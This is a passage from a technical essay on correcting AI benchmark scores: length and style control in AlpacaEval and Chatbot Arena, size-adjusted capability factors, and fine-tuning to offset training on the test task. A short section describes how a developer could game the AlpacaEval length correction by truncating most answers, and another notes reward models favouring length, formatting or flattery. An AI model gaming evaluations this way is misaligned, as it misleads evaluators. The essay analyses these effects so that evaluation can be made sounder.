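Training the judge on pairs of answers rewritten to differ in length but not content addresses the main weakness of the AlpacaEval regression. If the content is the same, useful detail cannot explain why the judge prefers the longer answer. The method depends on how well the rewriting preserves content. A rewrite that removes an example along with the filler would train the reward model to give the example no credit. The method also requires retraining the judge, which evaluators can't do with human voters or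 a company's closed model. They could still use such pairs to measure how strongly a judge favors padding, and substitute that number for the φₘ estimated from ordinary answers in the AlpacaEval equation.

### Lengths that a model never produces

Deleting the length term amounts to predicting how a model would score if its answers were as long as the baseline's. That prediction is based on data if the model often writes answers of about that length, but it depends on the form of the regression equation if the model never does.

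Suppose a model's answers are between 2 and 4 standard deviations longer than the baseline's on every request. Since tanh(2) is 0.96 and tanh(4) is almost 1, the length feature hardly varies, and the data determine little more than the sum of the model term and φₘ. If the model wins 60 per cent of the time, that sum is about 0.4. A φₘ of 0 gives an adjusted win rate of 60 per cent, and a φₘ of 1 gives 36 per cent. Both values fit the data about equally well, so a model that pads every answer heavily is the hardest to correct.

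Dubois and colleagues recognised that a developer could exploit such predictions. For example, the developer might find 30 requests on which the model's answers are about as long as the baseline's and win 90 per cent of the time, then leave those answers intact and cut the other 775 to a few characters, so that they all lose. The raw win rate would be only 3.4 per cent. But in these data answers of equal length nearly always win and short answers always lose, so a regression can attribute the losses to length. With the length term set to zero, it could predict a win rate of nearly 90 per cent.

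Truncating GPT-4's answers gave a raw win rate of 3.7 per cent but an adjusted one of 25.9. This attack would not have helped GPT-4, because the four versions the paper lists all had adjusted scores of at least 30 with their answers intact. Regularisation, a penalty on large values of φₘ, makes the fit attribute poor results to the model first and to length only if necessary. Adding it had no noticeable effect on ordinary models and cut the adjusted score for the truncated answers to 12.2, which is still more than three times the raw win rate.

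The penalty also weakens the correction for heavy padders like the one above. When the data cannot separate the model's effect from the effect of its length, the penalty pushes φₘ towards zero, so most of the benefit of padding stays in the score.

Two simpler corrections were less accurate overall. Length normalisation divides the win rate by a function of the average difference in length. Length balancing averages the win rate for answers longer than the baseline's with the win rate for shorter ones.

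| Method | Rank correlation with Arena | Variation across verbosity prompts | Points gained by truncation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw win rate | 0.94 | 26% | 0 |
| Regression | 0.98 | 10% | 8.5 |
| Length normalisation | 0.96 | 15% | 3.6 |
| Length balancing | 0.95 | 15% | 40.8 |

Balancing fails badly under truncation because the few intact answers that are longer than the baseline's count for half of the score.

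Once a score stops rewarding length, even developers who don't try to game the correction gain more by working on other features that judges like, such as formatting or flattery. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) describes this shift in reward models and warns that suppressing length uniformly can remove informative content. In earlier work it cites, two methods for weakening the link between reward and length more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where people favoured the longer answer.

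### Style control in Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena's operators faced the same problem with human voters. Arena's ratings come from the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each model a strength β and makes the chance that A beats B depend on the difference. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), from the group that then ran the site, announced an extended version:

P(A beats B) = σ(β_A − β_B + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄)

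The four z's compare the two answers' length and their numbers of headers, lists and bold passages. Each is calculated as (A − B)/(A + B) and then standardised. Dividing by the sum makes the difference between 20 and 40 words count for much more than the difference between 500 and 520. Unlike AlpacaEval's correction, this correction uses the same coefficients for all models.

| Features included | Length | Lists | Headers | Bold |
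|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |
| Formatting only | – | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.056 |
| Length only | 0.267 | – | – | – |

A length coefficient of 0.249 means that an increase of one standard deviation in relative length raises the chance of winning an otherwise even contest from 50 to 56 per cent. The coefficient for lists falls from 0.111 to 0.031 when the regression includes length, because longer answers also tend to have more lists.

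The correction lowered Grok-2-mini from 6th to 18th place and GPT-4o-mini from 6th to 11th. Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th and Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 6th to 4th. A version of ChatGPT-4o stayed first. LMSYS also said Llama-3.1-405B rose substantially, but its published tables show the model staying 6th overall and rising from 4th to 3rd on hard prompts.

LMSYS acknowledged that the analysis was observational and that length and quality might share a cause. Its example was step-by-step reasoning, which makes an answer longer and can also make it more accurate. It hoped to run randomised trials of length and formatting.

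A rival leaderboard shows more clearly why such coefficients are hard to interpret. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes a regression that includes length, formatting and loading time. Answers 2,000 tokens (fragments of words) shorter than the competing answer won 20 per cent of the time, while those 2,000 tokens longer won 67 per cent. Users also seemed to prefer answers that took longer to load. Scale AI suggests that people may associate a wait with careful thought, but also allows for unmeasured causes. Models that reason before answering are slower, and they did better on hard questions in Scale AI's data, so loading time could partly reflect quality. Controlling for loading time alone moved the reasoning version of Claude Opus 4.1 from 2nd to 7th place.

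Tone is even less clearly a nuisance. In *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* (April 2025), Chen, Chiang and colleagues added emoji and sentiment to Arena's regression. The length coefficient barely changed, at 0.238, and voters generally preferred cheerful answers to neutral ones. But very negative answers beat neutral ones 54 per cent of the time. Chen and colleagues think this is because some users ask the chatbot to insult them, in which case the tone is part of doing the task well.

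*RSI Arena* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that style control became the default view of the Arena leaderboard in May 2025. Arena publishes its text, image-understanding, search and document rankings both with and without it. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), the search leaderboard went back to ordinary Bradley–Terry ratings by default in August 2025, because style had different effects there. The changelog also records that in May 2026 the regression gained two more covariates for votes collected during ordinary chats. One corrects for an advantage of the answer on the left, and the other for an advantage of models from the same company as the model that wrote the earlier part of the conversation. Position on the screen is much safer to subtract than length, because it doesn't depend on what the answer contains.

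### When the voters like long answers too

Dubois and colleagues judged their correction partly by its agreement with Arena, whose ratings had no style control at the time. They called Arena a silver standard and accepted that its voters might respond to surface features. This test has a problem if voters like long answers, because a correction that removed the entire effect of length would then produce scores that disagree with Arena's ratings.

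Suppose the AI judge's scores equal Q + L and Arena's ratings equal Q + bL, where L is length, Q is quality apart from length, and b is how strongly voters favor length. Q and L are independent, and each has a variance of 1. Perfectly correcting the judge's scores for length leaves Q.

| Voters' liking for length (b) | Correlation of raw scores with Arena | Correlation of perfectly corrected scores with Arena |
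|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| 0.3 | 0.88 | 0.96 |
| 0.6 | 0.97 | 0.86 |

If b is above about 0.41, removing the whole length effect makes the score agree less well with Arena than leaving it uncorrected. If b is 0.3, removing the whole effect improves agreement, but leaving 30 per cent of it in place would make agreement perfect. The rise from 0.94 to 0.98 therefore suggests that GPT-4 Turbo's judgments favoured long answers more than Arena votes did, and that the correction reduced the difference. This makes the adjusted score a better forecast of Arena votes, but does not establish that it estimates preference at equal length.

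A comparison with style-controlled Arena ratings would be fairer, but useful detail can bias the length coefficient in those ratings as well as in the score under test. If both biases run in the same direction, the two corrected rankings can agree because they share the same error. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026), which applies style control to a French voting site, warns against reading the adjusted coefficient as a measure of skill alone.

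The effect of length can be hard to estimate, as in *RSI Arena*, where ten AI agents each trained a chatbot from the same base model. People compared these chatbots with one another and with NVIDIA's own chatbot built on that base, and the longer answer won 72 per cent of decisive votes. Across the ten models, controlling for style lowered the correlation between rating and typical answer length only from 0.78 to 0.72. Either the correction removed too little, or the better models also wrote longer answers. The agents then received the votes and trained their models for three more days. In a new set of votes, the length coefficient rose from 0.17 to 0.39, but the confidence intervals overlap, so some of the change may be due to chance.

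In the second round, the median answer from the chatbot trained by DeepSeek V4.1 Flash grew from 61 tokens to 508. Its style-controlled rating rose from 207 points below NVIDIA's chatbot to 35 below. In the first round, a fifth of its answers had been shorter than 150 characters, so much of the added length was probably useful. A correction that cancelled the whole gain would have hidden a real improvement, but the votes alone are not enough to determine how much of the gain was real.

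Style control also changed which model looked best. After the second round, NVIDIA's chatbot and the one trained by GPT-6 Astra were level in the ratings with style control. But in 65 direct contests between them, voters chose NVIDIA's 39 times and the other 18 times. Some of these contests used web search, and the ratings exclude those. A company choosing between the two for its customers should give more weight to the direct contests.

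Questions with a known correct answer can be used to test a length correction without relying on voters' taste. *One Bias After Another* (2026) reports how often reward models preferred a correct solution to an incorrect one on school arithmetic problems, before and after researchers removed a length signal from the models.

| Reward model | Correct solution concise: before | After | Correct solution verbose: before | After |
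|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5 | 45.8 | 83.7 | 46.6 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9 | 84.5 | 71.0 | 81.4 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2 | 81.9 | 56.2 | 75.5 |

The older DeBERTa model did well only when the correct solution was long. Without the length signal, it scored slightly below the 50 per cent expected from guessing, whether the correct solution was long or concise, so it had apparently been rewarding length and could not recognise correct arithmetic at all. The other two models had the opposite bias and were worse at recognising a correct solution when it was long. Removing the length signal fixed most of this with almost no loss of accuracy on concise solutions. A correction based on the assumption that every judge favours long answers would have made these two models worse.

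## Should model size be removed from a capability estimate?

A language model's size is its number of parameters, the numerical values that training adjusts. Larger models do better on almost every benchmark, so a measure of general ability drawn from benchmark scores may measure little more than size. Regression can remove the effect of size, but developers build larger models to make them more capable, so the correction could also remove much of the capability the estimate is meant to measure.

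### From a table of scores to a few capabilities

Suppose an evaluator has a table of scores with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. Factor analysis summarises the table by assuming that a few hidden abilities produce all the scores:

x = Lf + e

Here x is one model's list of scores and f is its list of hidden abilities, called factors. L contains the loadings, which measure how strongly each benchmark depends on each factor. e is the part of each score specific to that benchmark, such as the effect of its wording.

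With a single factor and standardised scores, the correlation between two benchmarks is the product of their loadings, so an analyst can calculate the loadings from the correlations. Suppose the correlation is 0.72 between benchmarks A and B, 0.63 between A and C, and 0.56 between B and C. The square of A's loading is then 0.72 × 0.63 / 0.56 = 0.81. The loadings of A, B and C are therefore 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, and the factor accounts for an average of 65 per cent of the variance in the three benchmarks.

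Principal component analysis has no error term. Its components are weighted sums of the scores, ordered by how much they vary across models. In the same example, the first component accounts for 76 per cent of the variance, because it also absorbs variation specific to single benchmarks. Kearns expects components to be worse at predicting scores on new benchmarks, because quirks of the old ones get into the capability estimates.

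With several factors, different sets of loadings can fit the data equally well. One solution might have factors called "mathematics" and "language", and another might have "general ability" and "mathematics rather than language". Analysts choose between such solutions by a procedure called rotation, usually preferring the one easiest to interpret. So the number of large factors in a published result partly reflects that choice.

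### The factor that tracks size

In *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) analysed the scores of 29 models on 27 tasks. They found three factors that together explained 82 per cent of the variance, which they interpreted as comprehension, language modelling (predicting the next word) and reasoning. All three rose with the logarithm of model size, with correlations of 0.70, 0.49 and 0.51 respectively. The statistical fit was poor, as they expected with so few models, but a Bayesian analysis better suited to small samples produced much the same factors.

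Kearns describes a later study of 591 models, in which Ilić and Gignac found a factor that loaded heavily on every benchmark and accounted for 66 per cent of the variance. They named it "Artificial General Ability". Model size explained 25 per cent of the variation in it.

Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, used principal components for a different purpose. A scaling law is a formula that predicts a model's performance from the resources used to train it. Researchers normally fit one to a single family, meaning models that a developer trained in the same way at different sizes, and few families have enough members. Ruan and colleagues instead combined 77 models from 21 families:

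S ≈ θ_f log C + ν_f

σ⁻¹(E) ≈ βᵀS + α

C is the training computation, and S is the list of the model's capabilities, which are its first few principal components. The slope θ_f and intercept ν_f are specific to family f, so families may differ in how efficiently they turn computation into capability. E is the error rate on a harder task, and β and α are the same for every family.

The first component explained nearly 80 per cent of the variation between models, and within each family it rose almost linearly with the logarithm of training compute. Using only models weaker than GPT-3.5, Ruan and colleagues could predict how well GPT-4 would perform as an agent. They needed no information about GPT-4's training, because S is calculated from benchmark scores alone.

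Ruan and colleagues want a common measure for comparing model families, so it helps that the first component tracks model scale. Kearns wants to know what the capabilities are, and objects that both methods produce a proxy for model size, which the developer already knows.

Kearns's own data show that this objection is only partly right. Scores on the 19 reasoning tasks had an average rank correlation of 0.64. Size explained 47 per cent of the variation in the dominant factor. But after Kearns subtracted what size predicts, the average correlation was still 0.48, and the largest eigenvalue, which measures the strength of the main component, fell by only a fifth. So models of equal size still differ in something that affects nearly all the tasks.

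### Capability, efficiency and profile

Whether to subtract the effect of size depends on what the evaluator wants to know. Suppose models with 8 billion parameters average 50 points in both mathematics and writing, and models with 70 billion average 70 in both.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 70 billion | 8 billion |
| Mathematics score | 72 | 56 |
| Writing score | 64 | 60 |
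| Average score | 68 | 58 |
| Average minus expected for size | −2 | +8 |
| Mathematics minus expected for size | +2 | +6 |
| Writing minus expected for size | −6 | +10 |

Someone who asks how capable each model is should use the average scores, which favour A by 10 points. A's extra parameters are part of why it can do more, and its users benefit from them. Subtracting the effect of size here repeats the mistake of adjusting for training budget, which removes the capability that the budget produced.

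Efficiency, or how capable a model is for its size, is a separate measure. B is more efficient because it scores 8 points above what is expected for its size, while the other model scores 2 points below. Researchers comparing training methods need this measure, and so does a company whose product has to run on a phone.

The last two rows of the table give each model's profile, which is how it differs from other models of the same size. Relative to other large models, A is better at mathematics than at writing, while B's advantage over other small models is greater in writing. These profiles can help assign models to jobs, but they do not show that B writes better than A.

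Size would be a nuisance for the first of these purposes only if it raised scores without raising capability. This could happen if larger models memorise more of the test questions that leak into their training data. An evaluator who subtracts the whole effect of size to remove that advantage also removes the part of the effect that reflects greater capability.

### A model with size inside it

The structured capabilities model, which Kearns proposes, lets size influence capabilities and lets capabilities influence scores, with an error at each step. Written out for AI model j, it is

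fⱼ = w log nⱼ + uⱼ

yⱼ = Lfⱼ + eⱼ

where nⱼ is the number of parameters, w measures how much each capability rises with size, and uⱼ is the part of capability that size does not explain. As in ordinary factor analysis, L contains the loadings and eⱼ the measurement error. The estimate of capability is the whole of fⱼ, so despite Kearns's complaint about factors that track size, this model does not subtract it. An evaluator interested in efficiency would use uⱼ.

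The scores yⱼ are on a transformed scale, because accuracy tends to rise slowly near the level of guessing, faster in the middle and slowly again near 100 per cent. If B is the proportion of correct answers and c is the proportion expected from guessing, then

y = log[(B − c)/(1 − B)]

On a test with four options, c is 0.25. A score of 62.5 per cent, halfway between chance and a perfect score, becomes 0, and a score of 70 per cent becomes 0.41.

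Kearns fitted the model to results from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public site that tested openly available models until March 2025. The data cover 4,395 models, ranging from under 1 billion to over 140 billion parameters. The 19 tasks come from BIG-Bench Hard, which includes detecting sarcasm, working out dates and tracking objects as people swap them. A statistical test suggested using five factors.

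| Measure of fit, with transformed scores | Without size | With size |
|---|---|---|
| CFI (higher is better) | 0.984 | 0.978 |
| RMSEA (lower is better) | 0.062 | 0.068 |
| SRMR (lower is better) | 0.011 | 0.014 |
| AIC (lower is better) | 222,038 | 218,743 |
| BIC (lower is better) | 222,703 | 219,439 |

CFI, RMSEA and SRMR measure how closely the equations reproduce the correlations in the data. Both versions fit well by the usual standards, but the version with size fits slightly worse. A likely reason is that size affects some tasks in ways that do not pass through the five factors. AIC and BIC measure how probable the equations make the observed scores, with a penalty for each extra parameter. Both improve when size is included, and Kearns counts this as the main success of the model. However, this is weak evidence about capabilities, because size correlates with the scores and including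 it should improve the predictions whether or not the factors mean anything.

Kearns also concludes that the general factor was an illusion created by leaving out size, but the transformation of the scores seems to have broken up that factor instead. In an ordinary factor analysis of the untransformed scores, one factor explained 72 per cent of the variance that the tasks share. In the structured model, which transforms the scores and includes a size term, the three largest factors explained 41, 36 and 14 per cent. When Kearns kept the transformation but left out size, the three largest explained 41, 37 and 14 per cent, so the size term made almost no difference. The new factors also still track size, which explains 38, 55 and 42 per cent of their variation. And since the method allows factors to correlate, a general ability could be present as a correlation between them.

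The factors are easier to interpret than a single general one. One covers counting, dates and simple formulas, and begins to rise in fairly small models. Another covers sarcasm and common-sense judgements about causes, and rises later. The third covers tasks with many steps to keep track of, and is high mainly in the largest models. This pattern would help someone decide how large a model a job requires, but a regression that removed size would hide it.

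### Predicting a missing task

Kearns also tested how well each method's capability estimates predict performance on a new task. For each of the 19 tasks, Kearns estimated the models' capabilities from the other 18 and fitted an equation relating those estimates to the lowest 80 per cent of scores on the omitted task. Kearns then used the equation to predict the top 20 per cent. The table gives the average squared errors on the transformed scale, with and without the hardest task to predict, which involves working out when someone was free to go somewhere.

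| Prediction from | All 19 tasks | Without the hardest task |
|---|---|---|
| Structured capabilities | 1.16 | 0.89 |
| Observational scaling laws | 1.47 | 0.99 |
| Size alone | 3.56 | 2.35 |

Both sets of capability estimates did far better than size alone, which is good evidence that they contain information beyond size. The difference between the two sets is much less certain. The structured model had the lower error on 12 of the 19 tasks, but a single task accounts for about 70 per cent of its total advantage. Kearns reports a p-value of 0.64 for the difference. A paired test is more suitable because both methods predict the same tasks, and it gives about 0.18 on the same figures. The principal components also came from untransformed scores and the factors from transformed ones, so even a clear advantage for the structured model would not show that including size was the reason.

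Kearns states several other limits. The study is observational, so it cannot establish that size or capabilities cause the scores. The factors came from an open-ended search rather than a test of a theory chosen in advance. All the tasks are multiple-choice puzzles from one benchmark, and they do not closely resemble practical work.

### Efficiency as a property of the family

Other researchers estimate efficiency directly. Maia Polo, Somerstep and colleagues (2024), in *Sloth*, borrow an equation that economists use to compare how well firms turn inputs into output:

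skill = α_f + β₁ log s + β₂ log t + β₃ log s · log t

Here s is the number of parameters and t is the amount of training text. The β's are the same for all families, while α_f is the efficiency of family f, which includes everything else about how the developer built it. Suppose a tenfold increase in size adds 0.8 to a skill when the amount of text stays the same. Then a 7-billion-parameter model from a family with an efficiency of 0.4 has the same skill as a model with about 22 billion parameters from an average family, which has an efficiency of 0, if both are trained on the same amount of text.

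*A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (Cai, Cui and colleagues, 2025) extends this approach to 285 models from 170 families. It avoids the ambiguity of rotation by assigning each of four skills a benchmark that measures only that skill. Efficiency in logical reasoning correlated at more than 0.5 with efficiency in mathematics and with efficiency in common sense. These correlations remain after accounting for size and the amount of training text, so they are further evidence that the general factor is more than a stand-in for size.

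The estimates for individual families are less reliable. Each family has fewer than two models on average, partly because Cai and colleagues treat a fine-tuned version, meaning one trained further on selected data, as a separate family. α_f also absorbs everything that size and the amount of text do not explain, so a family may look efficient because its developer found a better way to train or because its training data included questions like those in the benchmarks.

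### When nobody outside the company knows the size

These methods require parameter counts, which the developers of many leading models do not disclose. Even a published count can be ambiguous, because some models use only a fraction of their parameters for each word.

Size is also less informative about current models than it was about earlier ones. Developers now put much of their effort into post-training, which teaches a model to follow instructions and solve problems after it has learned to predict text. The effect was already visible in the data of Burnell and colleagues, who list both the original GPT-3 and its successor text-davinci-003 at 175 billion parameters. On a scale where the average model gets 0, GPT-3 scored −0.02 for reasoning and text-davinci-003 scored 3.58. A regression on size would predict equal scores for the two and count the whole difference as efficiency.

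Many models can also use more computation by reasoning at length before they answer. Epoch AI found that the best scores on its capability index rose by 14 points a year among reasoning models and 6 points a year among others. Reasoning models are also trained differently, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of longer reasoning. Evaluators can measure that effect when a developer lets them choose how much effort the model spends. They can test the same model at several settings, as they would with prompt formats, without changing its number of parameters.

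The Epoch Capabilities Index avoids the problem of unknown sizes by ignoring size. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, it assumes that

expected score = σ(α_b(C_m − D_b))

where C_m is the capability of model m, D_b is the difficulty of benchmark b, and α_b is how sharply that benchmark separates models of different capability. The only data are benchmark scores, with no assumption about computation, release date or developer. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) introduced the approach. The scale is arbitrary, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet set at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. A benchmark with a difficulty of 145.4 and a slope of 0.21 gives an expected score of 48 per cent to a model at 145 and 72 per cent to a model at 150.

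The current index covers 264 models and 59 benchmarks. According to Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks*, if a model has scores at several effort levels, the index takes the highest on each benchmark. This suits someone who wants to know the most a model can do, but two models with the same index may need very different amounts of computation to achieve it. Taking the maximum also slightly favours models tested at more effort levels, because they have more chances of a lucky score.

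The index therefore measures overall capability, including whatever size, post-training and longer reasoning contribute. It cannot measure efficiency. If a model's size is undisclosed, a buyer could compare its capability with the price of an answer, though prices also depend on the profit the developer wants.

Epoch AI offers a version of the profile. Its *Domain-specific ECI* describes how it holds the benchmarks' difficulties and slopes fixed and re-estimates a model's capability from one field only. A model with a general index of 155 and a mathematics index of 160 does as well in mathematics as one would expect of a model with a general index of 160. The comparison is with models of equal general capability, whatever their size, so it needs no parameter counts.

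Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) reports that, by this measure, Anthropic's Claude models have mostly done better in software engineering and worse in mathematics than their general index predicts. The gap in mathematics had shrunk to less than a point for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7. As with "Claudiness", the cause could be the developer's priorities or practice for the tests. Epoch AI acknowledges that the index overestimates models whose developers have optimised them for its benchmarks.

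## Can scores be corrected for what a model was trained on?

Evaluators rarely know how many practice questions a developer mixed into the training text, so they can't include that number in a regression as they can prompt format or answer length. Some researchers have worked around this by giving all the models the same practice before the test. Others have compared a model's score on a published benchmark with its score on questions it is unlikely to have seen.

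### Practice and leaked answers

Developers can train a model on the test task without contaminating the training data with test questions. For example, training on 50,000 other four-option science questions will probably raise a model's score on a four-option science test, partly because the model learns how to respond to a list of options marked A to D.

Palavalli, Bertsch and Gormley (2024), in *A Taxonomy for Data Contamination in Large Language Models*, define contamination as any leak that gives a signal about the correct answer to at least one test item. This includes paraphrased items and answers without their questions. They do not count "prior task understanding", their term for a model having learned to do the task from other sources. Li and Flanigan (2024), in *Task Contamination*, also count training examples of the task as contamination, because developers often advertise a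 score as "zero-shot", meaning that the model had never seen an example of the task.

Practice on similar items can raise a score about as much as leaked answers can. Palavalli and colleagues gave the language model GPT-2 Large extra training on either the test items or an equal number of other items from the same dataset, then fine-tuned both versions on the ordinary training set. The two versions mostly did about equally well on summarisation. The model did clearly better only when the researchers fine-tuned it directly on the test items. GPT-2 Large is tiny by current standards, and a larger model might have memorised more. But the result suggests that a model can benefit from seeing test data without memorising the answers.

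### The lead of newer models

Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt tried to measure how much of the apparent progress in language models came from training on the test task. The 2025 version of their paper covers 56 base models (models that have had only their initial training on text) with 70 million to 70 billion parameters. The newest models are from mid-2024, so the numbers are partly out of date, but the design is still the clearest example of a correction for training.

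Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues began with a regression:

A = α max(0, log C − c) + θN + r + ε

A is a model's accuracy, and C is the computation used in its initial training, estimated as six operations per parameter for each token of text. c is the logarithm of the amount of computation below which models do no better than guessing. Above that amount, accuracy rises by α for each unit of log C. r is the accuracy expected from guessing, which is 0.25 on a test with four options, and ε is noise. N, which stood for the nuisance in earlier sections, here equals 1 for models trained after November 2023 and 0 for older ones. θ is therefore the average lead in accuracy of newer models over older ones that used the same amount of computation.

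Suppose α is 0.15 for each tenfold increase in computation and models start to beat guessing at 10²² operations. An older model trained with 10²⁴ operations should score 0.25 + 0.30 = 0.55 on a four-option test. If θ is 0.073, a newer model with the same computation should score 0.623.

The estimate of θ was 0.073 on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and 0.191 on GSM8K, a test of school arithmetic. The equation explained more than 90 per cent of the variation in both cases, but a good fit does not show which effects make up θ. Newer models may have learned from cleaner text, had better designs, seen leaked test questions or had more practice at the task, and θ includes the effects of all of these.

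Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues chose late 2023 as the dividing line because that is when developers' technical reports began to mention practices that amount to training on the test task. Qwen and OLMo 1.7's developers included instructions and answers in the pretraining data, while Gemma and Llama 3's developers chose their data mixture partly by checking benchmark scores. These reports make training on the test task a plausible explanation, but they don't quantify it for each model.

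An evaluator could try to correct the scores by subtracting θN, which takes 7.3 points from every newer model's MMLU score. Suppose practice raised one newer model's score by 12 points and another's by 2. The subtraction leaves the first score 4.7 points too high and the second 5.3 points too low. If the newer models' lead came from better text, the subtraction removes points that reflect real capability from all their scores. Li and Flanigan acknowledge the same weakness in their own comparisons by date, which they say are likely to detect the effects of practice but also to raise false alarms, because other things change over time too.

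### Giving every model the same practice

The paper's argument therefore rests on an experiment in which Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues fine-tuned all 56 models on the same task data and tested them again. For MMLU, they used about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks, and for GSM8K, they used about 600,000 mathematics problems. Each model went through its data three times.

After the fine-tuning, θ was only 0.005 in size on both benchmarks and no longer statistically significant. The older models had caught up. Many of them improved a great deal, including some that had been guessing and then gained double digits, while the newer models improved less, as one would expect if they had already had similar practice. Unlike subtracting θN, fine-tuning also adjusts each model by its own amount, and nobody has to know how much practice the model had before.

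The procedure takes much more computing than the tests themselves. Fine-tuning took about 10,000 hours of GPU time, compared with about 400 for running all the tests. In the first version of the paper, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues warned that suitable practice data may be scarce for many tasks, and that an evaluator would struggle to correct for a developer's proprietary data. Evaluators also need permission to fine-tune the models, and many companies do not give it for their best ones.

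### Recreating the lead

To check the method, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues produced a lead whose cause they knew. They fine-tuned copies of the larger pre-November 2023 models on the task data and compared them with older models that had not been fine-tuned this way. The fine-tuned copies led by 0.086 on MMLU and 0.223 on GSM8K, slightly more than the actual newer models did. When all the models in this comparison were then fine-tuned on the task data, both gaps fell to 0.006. The first version of the paper described a similar test that divided the older models at random into two groups. It produced gaps of 0.092 and 0.194, which the adjustment reduced to 0.005 and 0.016.

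So practice is enough to produce a lead of the observed size, and equal fine-tuning can remove a lead that practice produced. But the check doesn't show that fine-tuning would preserve a lead with some other cause. Kepler's analysts inserted artificial planets into their data to test whether their correction kept them. There was no equivalent test here, such as one using a group of models given better factual knowledge. The closest evidence is that models with more computation still scored much higher after the adjustment, so fine-tuning had not simply made all the models alike.

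Changing the format of the questions gives better evidence about the cause. MMLU normally lists four options and asks the model for a letter. In a completion test, the model is given only the question, and its choice is the answer to which it assigns the highest probability as a continuation. This is the normal format for ARC, which consists of school science questions, and HellaSwag, which asks for the most sensible continuation of a short description. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues rewrote ARC and HellaSwag as multiple-choice tests and ran MMLU as a completion test.

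| Benchmark | Gap with completion | Gap with multiple choice |
|---|---|---|
| ARC | 0.001 | 0.120 |
| HellaSwag | 0.012 | 0.114 |
| MMLU | 0.008 | 0.068 |

The newer models led by a wide margin only when the test listed the options. The gaps on the completion versions are not statistically significant, and the table gives only their sizes. If the newer models had known more science, they should also have led on the completion version of ARC, which has the same questions. The same reasoning counts against memorised answers as the main cause. Fine-tuning all the models on multiple-choice questions reduced the large gaps on ARC and HellaSwag to 0.014 and 0.009. Completion may be a less sensitive test of knowledge, but it's hard to see how that could shrink a 12-point gap to almost nothing.

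### What the causal argument assumes

An appendix to the paper sets out the argument as a causal diagram. The date N influences the amount of computation C, the amount of task training T and the accuracy A. Computation also influences both task training and accuracy. Written as equations, with f and g for the two effects of computation, this is

T = f(C) + φN + δ

A = g(C) + ψN + γT + ε

Here φ is how much more task training the newer models had, γ is how much each unit of that training adds to accuracy, and ψ is the effect of being newer apart from task training. δ and ε are noise, and constants are left out. Nobody observes T, but if fine-tuning brings every model to the same level t, then γT becomes the constant γt, and regressing the new scores on date and computation estimates ψ. A model's score before fine-tuning minus its score after is γ(T − t) plus noise, so regressing that difference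 on the same variables estimates γφ, the part of the newer models' lead due to task training.

| Part of the newer models' lead | MMLU (standard error) | GSM8K (standard error) |
|---|---|---|
| Through task training, γφ | 0.071 (0.018) | 0.168 (0.032) |
| For any other reason, ψ | −0.004 (0.009) | 0.000 (0.032) |

Task training is a mediator here, like answer length in the chatbot ratings, and ψ is a controlled direct effect. The length correction had to assume that nothing unmeasured influenced both length and preference. Fine-tuning avoids that assumption for task training because the evaluator sets the mediator instead of observing it. The standard errors still leave some room for other causes. On GSM8K, the results are compatible with newer models being about 6 points better or worse for reasons unrelated to task training.

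The method assumes that the benefit of practice levels off and that the fine-tuning was long enough to reach that level. If practice can add at most 20 points, and has added 3 to one model and 12 to another, enough fine-tuning brings both gains to 20. But if the fine-tuning adds only 5 points to each, the second model is still 9 points ahead. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues argue that the older models could not have caught up without reaching the limit. That is reasonable, unless the older models had some other advantage that happened to make up the difference.

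The correction also assumes that fine-tuning a finished model on practice material has much the same effect as including such material in its initial training. To support this, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues trained a classifier to tell older models from newer ones using their accuracy and the amount of computation used to train them. It was right 65 per cent of the time on MMLU and 74 per cent on GSM8K, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. After the older models were fine-tuned on practice material, it was right only 52 per cent of the time on MMLU and 53 per cent on GSM8K. With so few models and only two variables, the classifier's failure to tell the groups apart is fairly weak evidence that they are alike.

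The equations simplify by assuming that accuracy rises with log C in straight segments, with bends at 10²² and 10²³ operations, and that a unit of practice adds the same number of points to every model's accuracy. The diagram also leaves out hidden causes that affect both computation and accuracy. If developers with large budgets also have better data, the regression counts that advantage as an effect of computation. This would distort the comparison by date if the link between budgets and data changed over the period.

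### Three objections

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found similar results when they divided the models at dates other than November 2023. With the division at September 2023, the gaps were 0.074 on MMLU and 0.158 on GSM8K before fine-tuning, and 0.014 and 0.005 afterwards. With January 2024, they fell from 0.056 and 0.146 to 0.011 and 0.009. The researchers also divided the models by language instead of date. Models trained on both English and Chinese text led those trained mainly on English by 0.092 and 0.125, and these gaps also nearly disappeared after fine-tuning. So the date matters only as a rough indicator of which models had already been trained on tasks like those in the benchmarks.

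The fine-tuning settings might have favoured the older models. Several newer models, including Llama 3 8B and Gemma 7B, became less accurate at the standard learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes a model. The researchers had to reduce it for these models. To test whether the settings mattered, they tried five learning rates on the MMLU practice data and used the best one for each newer model, while keeping the original settings for the older models. The gap between newer and older models moved from −0.005 to 0.005. This answers the objection for MMLU, but the researchers did not repeat the search for mathematics.

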